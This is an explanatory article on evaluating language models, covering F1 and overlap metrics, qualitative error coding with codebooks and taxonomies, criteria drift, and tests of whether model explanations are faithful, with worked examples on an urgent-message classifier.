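# Using qualitative human-computer interaction methods alongside benchmark metrics to evaluate language models

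## What does an F1 score show, and what does qualitative analysis add?

Large language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that generate text to answer questions, summarise documents and sort messages. People who build or buy them usually compare them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which normally produces an aggregate metric, one number that summarises performance over all the items. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters* that the task and the metric together stand for a phenomenon that nobody can measure directly. GSM8K, for instance, stands for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

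Qualitative analysis is the systematic interpretation of texts, sessions or interviews to find out what kinds of thing happen and why. To evaluate a language model this way, researchers read its outputs closely, or watch and question the people who use it. Published evaluations rely heavily on numbers. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 95% used automatic metrics. The share using any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period. By 2025, more papers used an LLM judge (46%), a language model that grades model outputs, than human evaluation.

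### Precision, recall and F1

F1 comes from research on document search. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) traces it to an effectiveness score that van Rijsbergen published in 1979. It needs three counts: the hits, or true positives (TP); the false alarms, or false positives (FP); and the misses, or false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, TP/(TP+FP). Recall is the share of right items that the system finds, TP/(TP+FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

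F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a tenth of all messages are urgent and a classifier labels every message urgent, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.10. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

An invented example shows what the number leaves out. A model must find the 100 urgent messages among 1,000, and three candidates produce these results:

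| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Misses | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Non-urgent messages left alone | 880 | 880 | 865 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Compared with A, C misses half as many urgent messages but raises fifteen more false alarms. Their F1 scores are equal because false alarms and misses enter the formula only as a sum, a property Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Any classifier whose errors add up to half its hits will score 0.80. But the difference between A and C would matter to anyone running the service. C is the better model if a miss does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm, and A is better below that ratio.

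A weighted version of the score, Fβ, lets the evaluator express such a preference by treating recall as β times as important as precision. With β = 2, C scores 0.86 and A stays at 0.80. With β = 0.5, C drops to 0.75. The evaluator has to choose β, which requires finding out how much a missed message harms the sender and how much a false alarm burdens the staff. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls the measure unsuitable in most contexts. The formula also excludes the 880 messages that A rightly left alone, so the score would be the same if there were 88,000 of them.

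Reporting precision and recall beside F1 shows that A and C differ, but it doesn't separate A from B, whose counts are the same in every cell. No metric calculated only from those counts can distinguish the two. A's twenty misses vary in length and subject and have no common thread. B's are all indirectly worded requests, such as "I took the last tablet this morning and the pharmacy is shut until Monday." Opitz observes that reducing a table of counts to one number is bound to lose information. With A and B, the information was lost a step earlier, when each model's twenty missed messages were reduced to a count.

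If those twenty were the only indirect requests in the set, then B finds every urgent message that states the need outright and none that only hints at it. On a service where forty of every hundred urgent messages are indirect, B's recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, while A's should stay roughly the same. Unlike A's developers, B's developers also know what kind of example to add to its training data or instructions.

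Once a reader has spotted the pattern in B's misses, anyone can count it, and a separate score for indirect messages would show B's weakness. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a tutorial on testing classifiers in biomedical work, recommends breaking scores down in a similar way, by patient or medical centre, because a model with a strong pooled score can still do badly at one centre. Hospitals already record which centre a scan came from, but the message data had no label for indirect wording until somebody read the misses.

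### Averages and overlap scores

Two reports of "F1" may also refer to different calculations when a task has several classes. Macro F1 is the plain mean of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 averages the same scores in proportion to class size. Micro F1 is a single score calculated from the counts pooled over all classes. When every item gets exactly one label, a false alarm for one class is always a miss for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy, the share of items labelled correctly.

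Model A's scores differ depending on how F1 is calculated, even though they all describe the same thousand decisions. Its F1 is 0.80 for the urgent class and 0.98 for "not urgent" when that is treated as a second class. The macro average is 0.89, while the micro and weighted averages are both 0.96. A model that never flagged anything would still get a micro F1 of 0.90, but its macro F1 would be 0.47.

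Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the F1 scores of the classes; the other averages precision and recall across classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. Here, A narrowly beats C by the first formula (0.889 to 0.887) but narrowly loses by the second (0.889 to 0.891). Opitz later surveyed shared tasks, competitions in which research groups test systems on the same data, and found that organisers often gave no convincing argument for their choice of metric.

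Question answering uses another F1, which compares words. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, treats the model's answer and the reference answer as bags of words, ignoring order, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the final score is the average over all questions.

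Partial credit is useful because a good answer can differ from the reference in wording. People who answered the SQuAD questions matched the reference exactly only 77.0% of the time but reached an F1 of 86.8%. The mismatches came mostly from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that earns 0.67 under the SQuAD rules. For this reason, *MemRR* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory for text and images, still reports word-overlap F1 alongside the verdicts of LLM judges.

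Overlap is only a rough measure of correctness, however. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the reference is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1.00, while "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40, or 0.50 if the scorer drops the article as in SQuAD. The wrong answer "Not Sweden" would score 0.67. The paper also tests one model on one benchmark of long conversations with three different answering prompts. Mean F1 rose from 18.7% to 36.1% to 52.9%, and the paper attributes the whole difference to answer length. The prompts may well have differed in other ways, but the model and the conversations stayed the same, so a 34-point gap between two *systems* on such a test could come from phrasing alone. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compares exact match and F1 with LLM judges and human assessments, and concludes that exact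 match and F1 both underestimate what the models get right.

### What makes an analysis qualitative

Anyone who read the answer "The country is Sweden" would see that it is right, but reading alone is not qualitative analysis. In *What is Qualitative in Qualitative Research*, the sociologists Aspers and Corte (2019) reviewed 89 texts that use or try to define the term "qualitative" and found no agreed definition. They propose defining qualitative research as a process of moving repeatedly between material and ideas, in which researchers get close to what they study and arrive at new distinctions that improve understanding.

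Aspers and Corte's contrast between qualitative and quantitative work is useful for evaluators. A quantitative study starts from variables fixed in advance and measures how often or how much something occurs, or what goes with what. A comparison of men's and women's wages, for example, uses the categories "men", "women" and "wage" throughout. In a qualitative study, the categories may change as the research proceeds. Aspers and Corte's model case is Howard Becker's interview study of how people become marijuana users. Theories at the time explained drug use by predisposition. Becker interviewed fifty users and found a sequence of learning that no existing variable described: people first learn the technique, then learn to recognise the effects, then learn to enjoy them.

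By that test, a five-point rating is quantitative, even when a human gives it. The scale and the quality to rate ("How coherent is this text?") are set before the rater sees the first output, and they don't change in response to what the rater notices. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) lists such scales as a quantitative method. If staff in the invented example rated the seriousness of each missed message from 1 to 5, A might average 3.7 and B 3.8. Like the F1, these ratings would give no information about indirect wording. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field, raises the related problems that raters often do not explain their ratings and that a rating does not identify the passage at fault.

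In the literature, "human evaluation" mostly means ratings. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used rating scales of this sort. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of work on generated poems, stories and similar texts, also found numerical questionnaires to be the norm. It classes the few papers that asked annotators open-ended questions as qualitative. Another paper included a comments field but discussed only the closed questions.

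The boundary between qualitative and quantitative work is less firm than the definition may suggest. Aspers and Corte themselves hold that quantitative work has a qualitative side. For example, someone had to read messages and decide what "urgent" means before anyone could count hits. A qualitative finding can also become a variable, as when an observation about "indirect wording" later becomes a row in the score table.

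Evaluators of language models use five main qualitative methods. In coding, a reader attaches short labels to outputs and groups the labels into kinds of error. In examining explanations, an evaluator checks whether a model's answer depends on the evidence it selected, the reason it wrote or the reasoning it displayed. In interviews, users describe what they were trying to do and where the output helped or hindered them. In think-aloud sessions, users voice their thoughts while working on a task, and an observer notes where they hesitate or go wrong. In expert review, a specialist checks the outputs or the interface against set principles, or walks through a task as a user would.

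### Why evaluators turned to human-computer interaction

In their lecture slides *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies*, Xiao, Blodgett and colleagues note that developers of language models commonly read samples of output, often without a formal method. One practitioner they quote said, "it just comes down to me reading a lot of samples". Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that designs and evaluates computer systems for human use, have spent decades making such work more systematic. They adopted the social sciences' concern with reliability (whether a measurement would come out the same again) and validity (whether it measures what it should), and they treat interviews and observation as evidence on a par with timings and error rates. Xiao and colleagues assign quantitative methods to questions about how well a system does, and qualitative methods to questions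 about what happens and why.

Human-computer interaction researchers first asked how often a machine failed, then how fast it ran, then how well its users performed, and only later whether it was easy to use and what using it was like. Model evaluation began with accuracy and has started to make a similar shift.

Liao and Xiao (2023) make the fullest argument for borrowing from human-computer interaction in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*. They start from Mark Ackerman's argument, made in 2000 about software for group work, that there will inevitably be a gap between what people need in a given setting and what a technical system can provide, because human activity is flexible and depends on context while computation is rigid. Liao and Xiao call this the socio-technical gap and think it has become more pressing because a few general-purpose models now power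 a wide range of applications, so one model's shortcomings appear in all of them. Someone choosing a model for a product wants to know whether it will meet the needs of that product's users. An evaluation can help them judge this only to the extent that its tasks resemble the real situation, which Liao and Xiao call context realism, and its measures reflect what the users require, which they call human requirement realism.

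Liao and Xiao's running example is a model that summarises earlier emails and chats so that a person can write the next message. They assume this person needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps them decide what to write. A standard summarisation benchmark compares the output with a reference, such as the preview sentence a journalist wrote for a news article or a summary an annotator wrote from generic instructions. A close match to either is weak evidence that the summary will help someone reply to a colleague. Human ratings of fluency or coherence capture more of what people want, but raters who do not know who is replying, or to what, cannot judge whether a summary helps with the reply. Studies of real users doing their own work are the most realistic, but they cost the most. Liao and Xiao therefore want evaluators to learn from field studies what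 people need, design rating questions from that, build automatic metrics last, and check the cheaper methods against the more realistic ones.

Their position paper does not measure how wide the gap is. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks offers some indirect support. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure. These figures show that designers often leave the gap unexamined. A benchmark with artificial tasks might still predict usefulness quite well, but in most cases nobody has checked. The argument still has supporters. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes adopting the established design methods of human-computer interaction wholesale instead of inventing new ones for AI, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered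 Large Language Models* (2026) divides evaluation into levels for the model, the people who use it and society.

### The case for scores

One defence of benchmarks is that they can aim to measure general abilities, such as reasoning, as standardised tests do for people. Liao and Xiao reply that test designers validate such tests by how well they predict success in later life, and that a benchmark would need the same kind of evidence from actual use. This demand is fair, but it doesn't weaken the practical case for scores.

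A benchmark runs in open-source software, needs no recruited participants, and can be rerun after every change to the model. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, notes that human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale. A fixed metric such as F1 gives the same value for the same outputs, while a panel of readers may not. It also lets people working separately compare results. Shrivastava (2025) criticizes benchmarks in *DICE* but grants that they give developers a standard way to track progress and find weaknesses, and give users a way to choose between models. Diyi Yang, in *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*, a lecture at Stanford University, adds that benchmarks provide a controlled setting, whereas in a study of a whole application it is hard to separate the model's contribution from everything else. A think-aloud session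 with six users may explain a failure very well without showing which of two models fails more often.

Comparing models' scores also requires estimating their uncertainty. Model A's recall of 0.80 was measured on 100 urgent messages, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.87, and a model with a recall of 0.84 is not clearly better. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

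Simple word- and character-overlap metrics can show which system is better on average but still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is good. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a question-answering dataset about local knowledge, these metrics correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness when used to rank whole systems on the text questions, probably because so many of the answers were names. For single answers the correlations were generally lower, and even the better-performing LLM judges reached only about 0.6 to 0.8.

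Liao and Xiao accept evaluation that takes few resources for an early academic paper on a new algorithm, but they would call it irresponsible for an organisation to rely only on such evaluation when it makes a model widely available.

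## How are a model's errors read and sorted into categories?

In the invented example, model B missed twenty urgent messages and wrongly flagged twenty others as urgent. To code these forty errors, an evaluator gives them short labels, or codes, and groups the codes into an error taxonomy, a structured set of categories for the ways outputs fail. Social scientists developed this procedure for interviews and field notes, and people who evaluate language models have borrowed it, sometimes loosely.

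### From first notes to a count

The evaluator first chooses which outputs to read. An evaluator can read forty errors in full but would have to sample from four thousand. In a random sample, each kind of error makes up roughly the same share as in the whole set. Sampling equal numbers from each kind of input instead keeps common kinds from crowding out rare ones. The evaluator then reads each output beside its input and the reference answer. B's output is only a label, so nearly everything of interest is in the message.

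Open coding means labelling the material without a list of categories prepared in advance. The first notes should stay close to the text. "Never asks for anything" is a good first note. "Model lacks common sense" is a poor one, because it is already a theory about the cause and would fit almost any error. Here are five of the messages B missed, with the reader's first note and the code the reader later settled on:

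| Missed message | First note | Code after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "I took the last tablet this morning and the pharmacy is shut until Monday." | Out of medicine for the weekend, never asks for anything | need left to inference |
| "Dad has slept since yesterday lunchtime and I can't get him to drink." | Two facts about someone else, no request | need left to inference |
| "Is it normal to still be bringing up water after three days?" | Looks like a request for information | question in place of a request |
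| "Sorry to be a pain, it's probably nothing, but the cut has started to smell." | Apologises, talks the problem down | need played down |
| "I don't want to waste anyone's time. My arm has gone numb again." | Afraid of being a nuisance | need played down |

The reader arrives at the codes in the last column by comparing messages. One sender wrote about their own tablets and another about a parent. That difference didn't seem to matter, but the lack of a request in both messages did, so the reader merged the two notes into one code. Merging all the notes this way gives three codes for the twenty misses: nine messages only imply the need, six ask a question instead of making a request, and five play down the need.

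In axial coding, the reader groups related codes into broader categories. All three codes describe messages in which the sender gives grounds for urgent action without asking for it, so they form the category "indirect request". Among the twenty false alarms, thirteen messages use an alarming word about a routine matter ("Where do I send the emergency contact form?") and five describe an emergency that is over. These two codes form a second category, "urgent wording, no present need". The reader thinks the other two messages were urgent and their reference labels are wrong, and sets them aside for a second opinion.

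Together, the two categories suggest that B's labels depend on how urgent a message sounds, regardless of the situation it describes, which would explain nearly all of its errors. This is only a hypothesis so far, but the evaluator could test it by rewriting the twenty missed messages so that each one asks for help outright, then running B on them again.

The reader now writes a codebook. According to Braun and Clarke's *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, a codebook typically contains a label and a definition for each code, instructions for recognising it, exclusions, and examples. The entry for "indirect request" might define it as a message that describes a situation needing action the same day, although the sender neither asks for action nor calls the matter urgent. A polite but explicit request, such as "Could someone ring me today?", would not count. "I don't know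 what to do" is a borderline case, and the codebook needs a rule for it. Without one, two readers may classify it differently, or the same reader may classify it inconsistently from one day to another.

Once the codebook is finished, the evaluator codes all forty errors again from the beginning, because the definitions changed during the first reading and the earliest labels follow the old ones. Counting the codes makes sense only after this second pass. The evaluator also has to state whether an output can have several codes, because if it can, the counts may add up to more than the number of outputs.

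### Reading the correct outputs too

To check whether indirect wording causes B's errors, the reader also goes through the eighty urgent messages that B caught. The forty errors are not enough on their own, because if most urgent messages were indirect, most misses would be too, whatever the cause. If none of the eighty is indirect, B missed every indirect request in the set. If sixty are, B caught three-quarters of the indirect requests, and its weakness is much milder than it seemed from the errors alone.

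The same check can weaken the evidence for a pattern. Suppose the reader draws 110 of the 880 messages that B rightly left alone and finds alarming words in 11 of them. That implies about 88 such messages among the 880, compared with the 13 that B flagged. B would then flag only about one in eight routine messages with an alarming word, so the words alone don't explain its false alarms, and the single explanation for both kinds of error looks weaker.

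Reading successful runs as well as failed ones helps show whether an error is associated with failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) sorts the failures of AI agents that carry out investigations, and its code "incorrect verification" covers agents that approve an erroneous result. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the code applied to 94% of failed runs but also to 50% of successful ones. Anyone who read only the failed runs would have blamed nearly every failure on it. With Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%, which is much better evidence that faulty checking is associated with failure.

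### Grounded theory and thematic analysis

Open and axial coding come from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss presented in a 1967 book. They wanted researchers to build theories from their data, when the usual practice was to collect data to test an existing theory. Grounded theorists compare each new passage with those they have already coded, write memos about the ideas that arise, and use their analysis so far to decide what to collect next. An evaluator taking this approach who had noticed B's trouble with indirect requests would look for more such requests in another month's messages.

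Strauss and Juliet Corbin later divided the coding into steps. A guide on the website of the qualitative analysis program MAXQDA lists them as open, axial and selective coding, the last of which integrates the categories into a theory. Their axial coding was stricter than the grouping that many evaluators now call axial coding. It required the researcher to look for the conditions that give rise to each phenomenon, the actions people take in response, and the consequences. Glaser objected, and in 1992 he published a reply subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* describes the reply as an attempt to separate the original method from a remodelled one. An evaluator who opens the first output with "hallucination" and "reasoning error" already in mind similarly risks forcing errors into those categories, since most can be made to fit one or the other.

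Thematic analysis is a looser family of methods for finding patterns in qualitative material, and it has no theory of its own. Braun and Clarke divide it into three schools. In coding-reliability analysis, several people apply a codebook independently and calculate how often they agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. In codebook analysis, researchers also use a written list of codes, but mainly to record the analysis as it develops and to share the work across a team, and they usually don't measure agreement. In reflexive analysis, which Braun and Clarke practise themselves, researchers accept that coding is unavoidably subjective and use their own perspective as a resource. They therefore don't take a second person's different coding of the same text as evidence that the first person was wrong.

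The schools also mean different things by a theme. Coding-reliability researchers often use topics as themes, such as "barriers to getting help", and collect whatever people said under them. Braun and Clarke define a theme as a meaning shared across the material, which the researcher develops late in the analysis. A reflexive researcher reading B's misses might develop the theme "people hide their need so as not to be a burden". This captures more about the senders than "indirect request" does, but two readers would find it harder to apply in the same way to a thousand messages.

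Evaluators who want to report error counts beside a benchmark score need a codebook, because a count such as "twenty indirect requests" is useful to another team only if that team would pick out roughly the same twenty. A reflexive analysis suits questions that don't end in a count, such as what a missed message means to the person who sent it. *Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990) proposes that the criteria for judging qualitative work should fit its procedures, so it would be unfair to fault a reflexive study for not reporting kappa, a measure of agreement between coders. Readers can reasonably ask about kappa when a study publishes counts.

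### How the reader's knowledge changes the codes

Errors in specialised answers can be hard to spot without expertise. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) compared what scientists and a model developer noticed in the same answers. The answers came from a system that retrieved passages from scientific papers and gave them to Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that is now several generations old. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on each answer. The scientists and the developer then open-coded the comments line by line.

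The developer and the scientists produced 49 different codes. Twenty came from both sides, fourteen only from the developer and fifteen only from the scientists. Many of the developer's own codes concerned extraction errors, such as ignoring a whole section, missing information in a table or inventing a table. The scientists' own codes were more about scholarly quality, such as vagueness, self-contradiction and small omissions that mislead. For an answer about early tests of a microphone array, the developer wrote "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The scientist, who knew that the answer had left out the main initial test, also recorded a chronological error.

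The numbers probably overstate the gap, because some of the difference is in wording, which merging is supposed to remove. For example, the scientists' list has "Incorrect notation" and the developer's has "Referenced wrong equation or math symbols", which describe almost the same fault.

The whole team spent three two-hour sessions on axial coding and arrived at seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (invented content), incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures. The team calls its method thematic analysis, following Braun and Clarke. Axial coding is a grounded-theory technique and is not part of Braun and Clarke's six phases, but they note that researchers often borrow such techniques to develop themes.

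Some of the team's decisions are good examples to follow when writing a codebook. They dropped the code "misleading" because it describes an effect that many different errors can have. They coded incorrect and incomplete answers separately, comparing the distinction to precision and recall, because incorrect answers need fact-checking and incomplete ones need more detail drawn out. They also used rules to separate similar codes. For example, a timeline that omits an event has a "chronological gap", while one that puts events in the wrong order shows "chronological confusion".

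Ten more scientists, all recruited through the same NASA research centre, then tested the categories on answers about their own papers. They first read the answers freely while thinking aloud, then worked through a 34-question checklist based on the taxonomy. During the free reading, all ten noticed answers that misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed made-up citation details. With the checklist, eight did, according to the study's table, though its text lists only five. One scientist also spotted an invented term during the free reading, and one an invented figure, but the checklist did not help the scientists find any more of either.

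Everyone read the answers freely before using the checklist, so part of the improvement may come from reading them a second time. A comparison group that read twice without the checklist would have shown how much. But the gain was largest for citations, which most of the scientists had not thought to check. This suggests that the checklist directed their attention, though it also tired them.

All seven categories came up again in the free comments. Martin-Boyle and colleagues take this as a sign that experts judge such answers consistently, but the same team did the coding and reused its earlier codes wherever they fitted, which weakens this evidence. Three new kinds of hallucination also appeared, including invented equations, so 68 answers had not been enough to find every kind.

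### From ratings to error patterns

Coding can also start from ratings. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied advice for people whose partners use phones, accounts or trackers to monitor and harass them. The team took 193 questions from research papers and online forums, chosen to cover 17 types and 28 means of abuse. Victims' questions made up 139 of them, and the rest looked like requests from would-be abusers. The team put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots made for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee.

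Two researchers rated 268 answers to the victims' questions, 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the other models. They consulted about three authoritative sources per question, then gave each answer one of three grades for accuracy and for completeness and marked it safe or unsafe. They found that 86% of the answers fell short on at least one criterion, which is alarming but of little use to a developer.

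The raters had also written down what was wrong or missing in each answer, and the team used these notes for open coding. They labelled each fault, merged similar labels and removed those that did not recur, which left 45 error patterns. In 21 cases, for example, a system recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment. A VPN hides a user's network address but does not stop any of these. In 16 cases a system advised changing passwords in response to online harassment, and in 19 it advised securing the home WiFi when the abuser lived in the house or had already installed spyware. All of this is standard security advice, so a reader can recognise the error only by checking the advice against the question. The most common pattern in the published selection, with 88 cases, was failing to warn against tipping off the abuser while collecting evidence.

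GPT-4o wrongly recommended a VPN in about 7% of its rated answers, and Ruth did so in about 12%. The raw counts, ten for GPT-4o and five for Ruth, make GPT-4o look worse only because the researchers rated more than three times as many of its answers. Removing labels that did not recur makes sense when looking for patterns, but it could also remove dangerous advice that appeared only once. The team checked agreement on the ratings but not on the patterns, on the grounds that it was looking for themes. That would be a normal position in a reflexive analysis, but it is harder to defend when the patterns are also counted in a table.

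Prakash and colleagues derived the patterns from GPT-4o's answers and then found no new ones in the other three systems. The four may well fail in similar ways, since Ruth and Aimee are built on Claude and GPT models. Readers who already have 45 labels may also be slower to notice an error that fits none of them.

### Using a taxonomy on other systems

In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents with different roles exchange messages to complete a task. Such systems often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks, and the scores don't show why. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read these systems' errors to find the reason.

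The team followed grounded theory more closely than the other two studies. Six experts read about 150 full transcripts of runs from five multi-agent frameworks, and each expert spent more than twenty hours on the work. They used open coding, which means labelling passages without preset categories, compared new passages with old ones, wrote memos, and continued until further transcripts showed no new kinds of failure. They then revised the definitions over three rounds and arrived at 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. The failures include not asking for clarification, ignoring what another agent said, and stopping before the task is complete.

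The count of 14 failure modes partly reflects how the team chose to divide them. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, had four annotators and lists 18 modes in four categories.

Other papers quickly adopted the taxonomy, including *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, which compares failed and successful runs. A shared codebook saves work and makes results comparable if it fits the new material. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the taxonomy to agents that make forecasts. Two of its three cases fitted easily. In the third, the agents had aligned on a midpoint, but the closest code was for agents that come to interpret the same target differently, which is nearly the opposite problem.

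*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of the older failure modes, including loss of conversation history, require agents to share one process, so they do not arise in this setting. Some of the failures that do arise are missing from the older list. An evaluator who borrows a codebook should therefore add a code for "none of these" and return to open coding if errors start to accumulate under it.

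### Criteria drift

Category definitions change even when one person reads the outputs of one model. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading.

In one study, nine practitioners who had built products on language models each had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool the researchers had made for writing automatic checks, and thought aloud while using it. In the task provided, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participant edited them and marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched those marks. Most participants settled on criteria before grading anything. Two graded some outputs first and found it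 very useful. A participant who had not graded first said afterwards that "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require it only of most items. Another participant was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant gave an output a bad mark to be consistent with earlier marks, despite not thinking it was bad.

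A reader who adds a criterion has usually found a real fault, as the reader of B's misses did with indirect requests. Loosening a criterion may correct one that was too strict, but it may also lower the standard to whatever the model produces. If the reader loosens a criterion while reading model A's outputs and then judges model B's by the original version, the comparison is invalid.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. They suspect that more time would not help and that the criteria may never settle completely. The study cannot establish this, because its nine participants had little time to repeat the cycle and most of them worked on the same task. The conclusion also applies to the criteria as a set. Individual criteria such as a word limit or a required format can be fixed at the start, and the participants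 were happy to leave such checks to code.

For everything else, a practical compromise is to revise the codebook freely on a pilot sample of outputs from every model under comparison, then freeze it. The evaluator applies the frozen codebook to all the models, preferably on outputs that weren't used to write it. If the developers later replace a model or rewrite its instructions, someone has to read a fresh batch of outputs without the codebook, because the new version may fail in ways the codebook doesn't cover.

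## What can a model's explanations tell an evaluator?

The code "indirect request" describes what model B's misses have in common, but not why B missed those messages. The evaluator could ask B to give a reason with each label. Suppose that for the message about the last tablet, B writes, "Not urgent, because the sender does not ask for anything." This reason is easy to believe because the reader already suspected it, but B may have arrived at the label in some other way and produced a suitable sentence to go with it.

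An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. They imagine a system whose explanation is both plausible and faithful, then replace the system with one that reaches the same answer by a different route but gives the same explanation. Users will find the explanation just as convincing, but it is no longer faithful.

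Evaluators deal with three kinds of explanation. Selected evidence is a set of words or sentences the model marks as the basis of its answer. A written reason is a short justification, like B's. Displayed reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the working a model writes before it answers. It can run to hundreds of steps in reasoning models, which developers train to work this way. A reader can judge whether any of these explanations is plausible by comparing it with the input and the answer. Testing whether it is faithful requires an experiment on the model, because the model could give the same explanation but reach its answer by a different process.

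### Silent facts and unused facts

*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) studies the sentences that question-answering systems select as evidence for their answers. The systems predate today's chatbots and were evaluated on HotpotQA, a benchmark of 113,000 questions. Each question comes with the opening paragraphs of ten Wikipedia articles. A system has to combine facts from two of the articles, ignore the other eight, and return both an answer and the sentences that support it.

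HotpotQA scores a system's answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, and its evidence by how many of the sentences it selects are in a reference set. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, the harmonic mean of joint precision (answer precision times evidence precision) and joint recall (answer recall times evidence recall).

The researchers read the outputs of two systems and found two recurring faults. The systems sometimes used sentences that they left out of their evidence, which the paper calls silent facts, and included sentences that had nothing to do with the answer, which it calls unused facts. One output had both faults. When asked for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana, the system correctly answered 900,000 km² and selected two sentences as evidence. One placed Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert, and the other was about the size of Ghanzi. It left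 out the sentence giving the desert's area.

The answer-F1 was 1. The system selected two sentences, one of which was among the two reference sentences, so the explanation-F1 was 0.5. Yet a user could not have checked the figure of 900,000 from the selected sentences. The explanation score can also be too harsh. If a system answers wrongly and selects exactly the sentence that caused the error, both scores may be 0, even though the user can now see what went wrong.

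From this reading the researchers developed two scores that need no reference answers. The first, FARM (the fact-removal score), comes from rerunning the system after deleting sentences:

FARM(k) = r(k) / (1 + i(k))

Here r(k) is the share of answers that change after the evaluator deletes up to k sentences that the system marked as relevant, starting with the most relevant, and i(k) is the share that change after the evaluator deletes up to k sentences marked as irrelevant. If the evidence is faithful, r(k) should be high and i(k) low. For the baseline system, deleting up to four relevant sentences changed 77.1% of answers and deleting up to four irrelevant ones changed 16.4%, so FARM(4) is 0.771/(1 + 0.164), or 0.66.

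The second score, LOCA (the answer-location score), checks whether the answer appears in the evidence:

LOCA = I / (A + O)

A is the number of answers, I is the number inside the selected sentences, and O is the number outside them. I and O can add up to less than A because some answers come from article titles, which never count as evidence. The baseline had 67.5% of its answers inside and 11.6% outside, so I/(A + O) is 0.675/1.116, or 0.60.

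Both scores have weaknesses. FARM penalises a system that uses two sentences containing the same fact, because removing either one leaves its answer unchanged. A system whose answer changed after every deletion would still score 0.5. A system can easily inflate its LOCA by selecting every sentence as evidence. In their 2022 study, Schuff and colleagues built an artificial system that gave the reference answers and presented all the sentences, about 41 per question, as evidence. Its LOCA was 0.998, the same as that of the reference evidence.

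### Did the better explanations help users?

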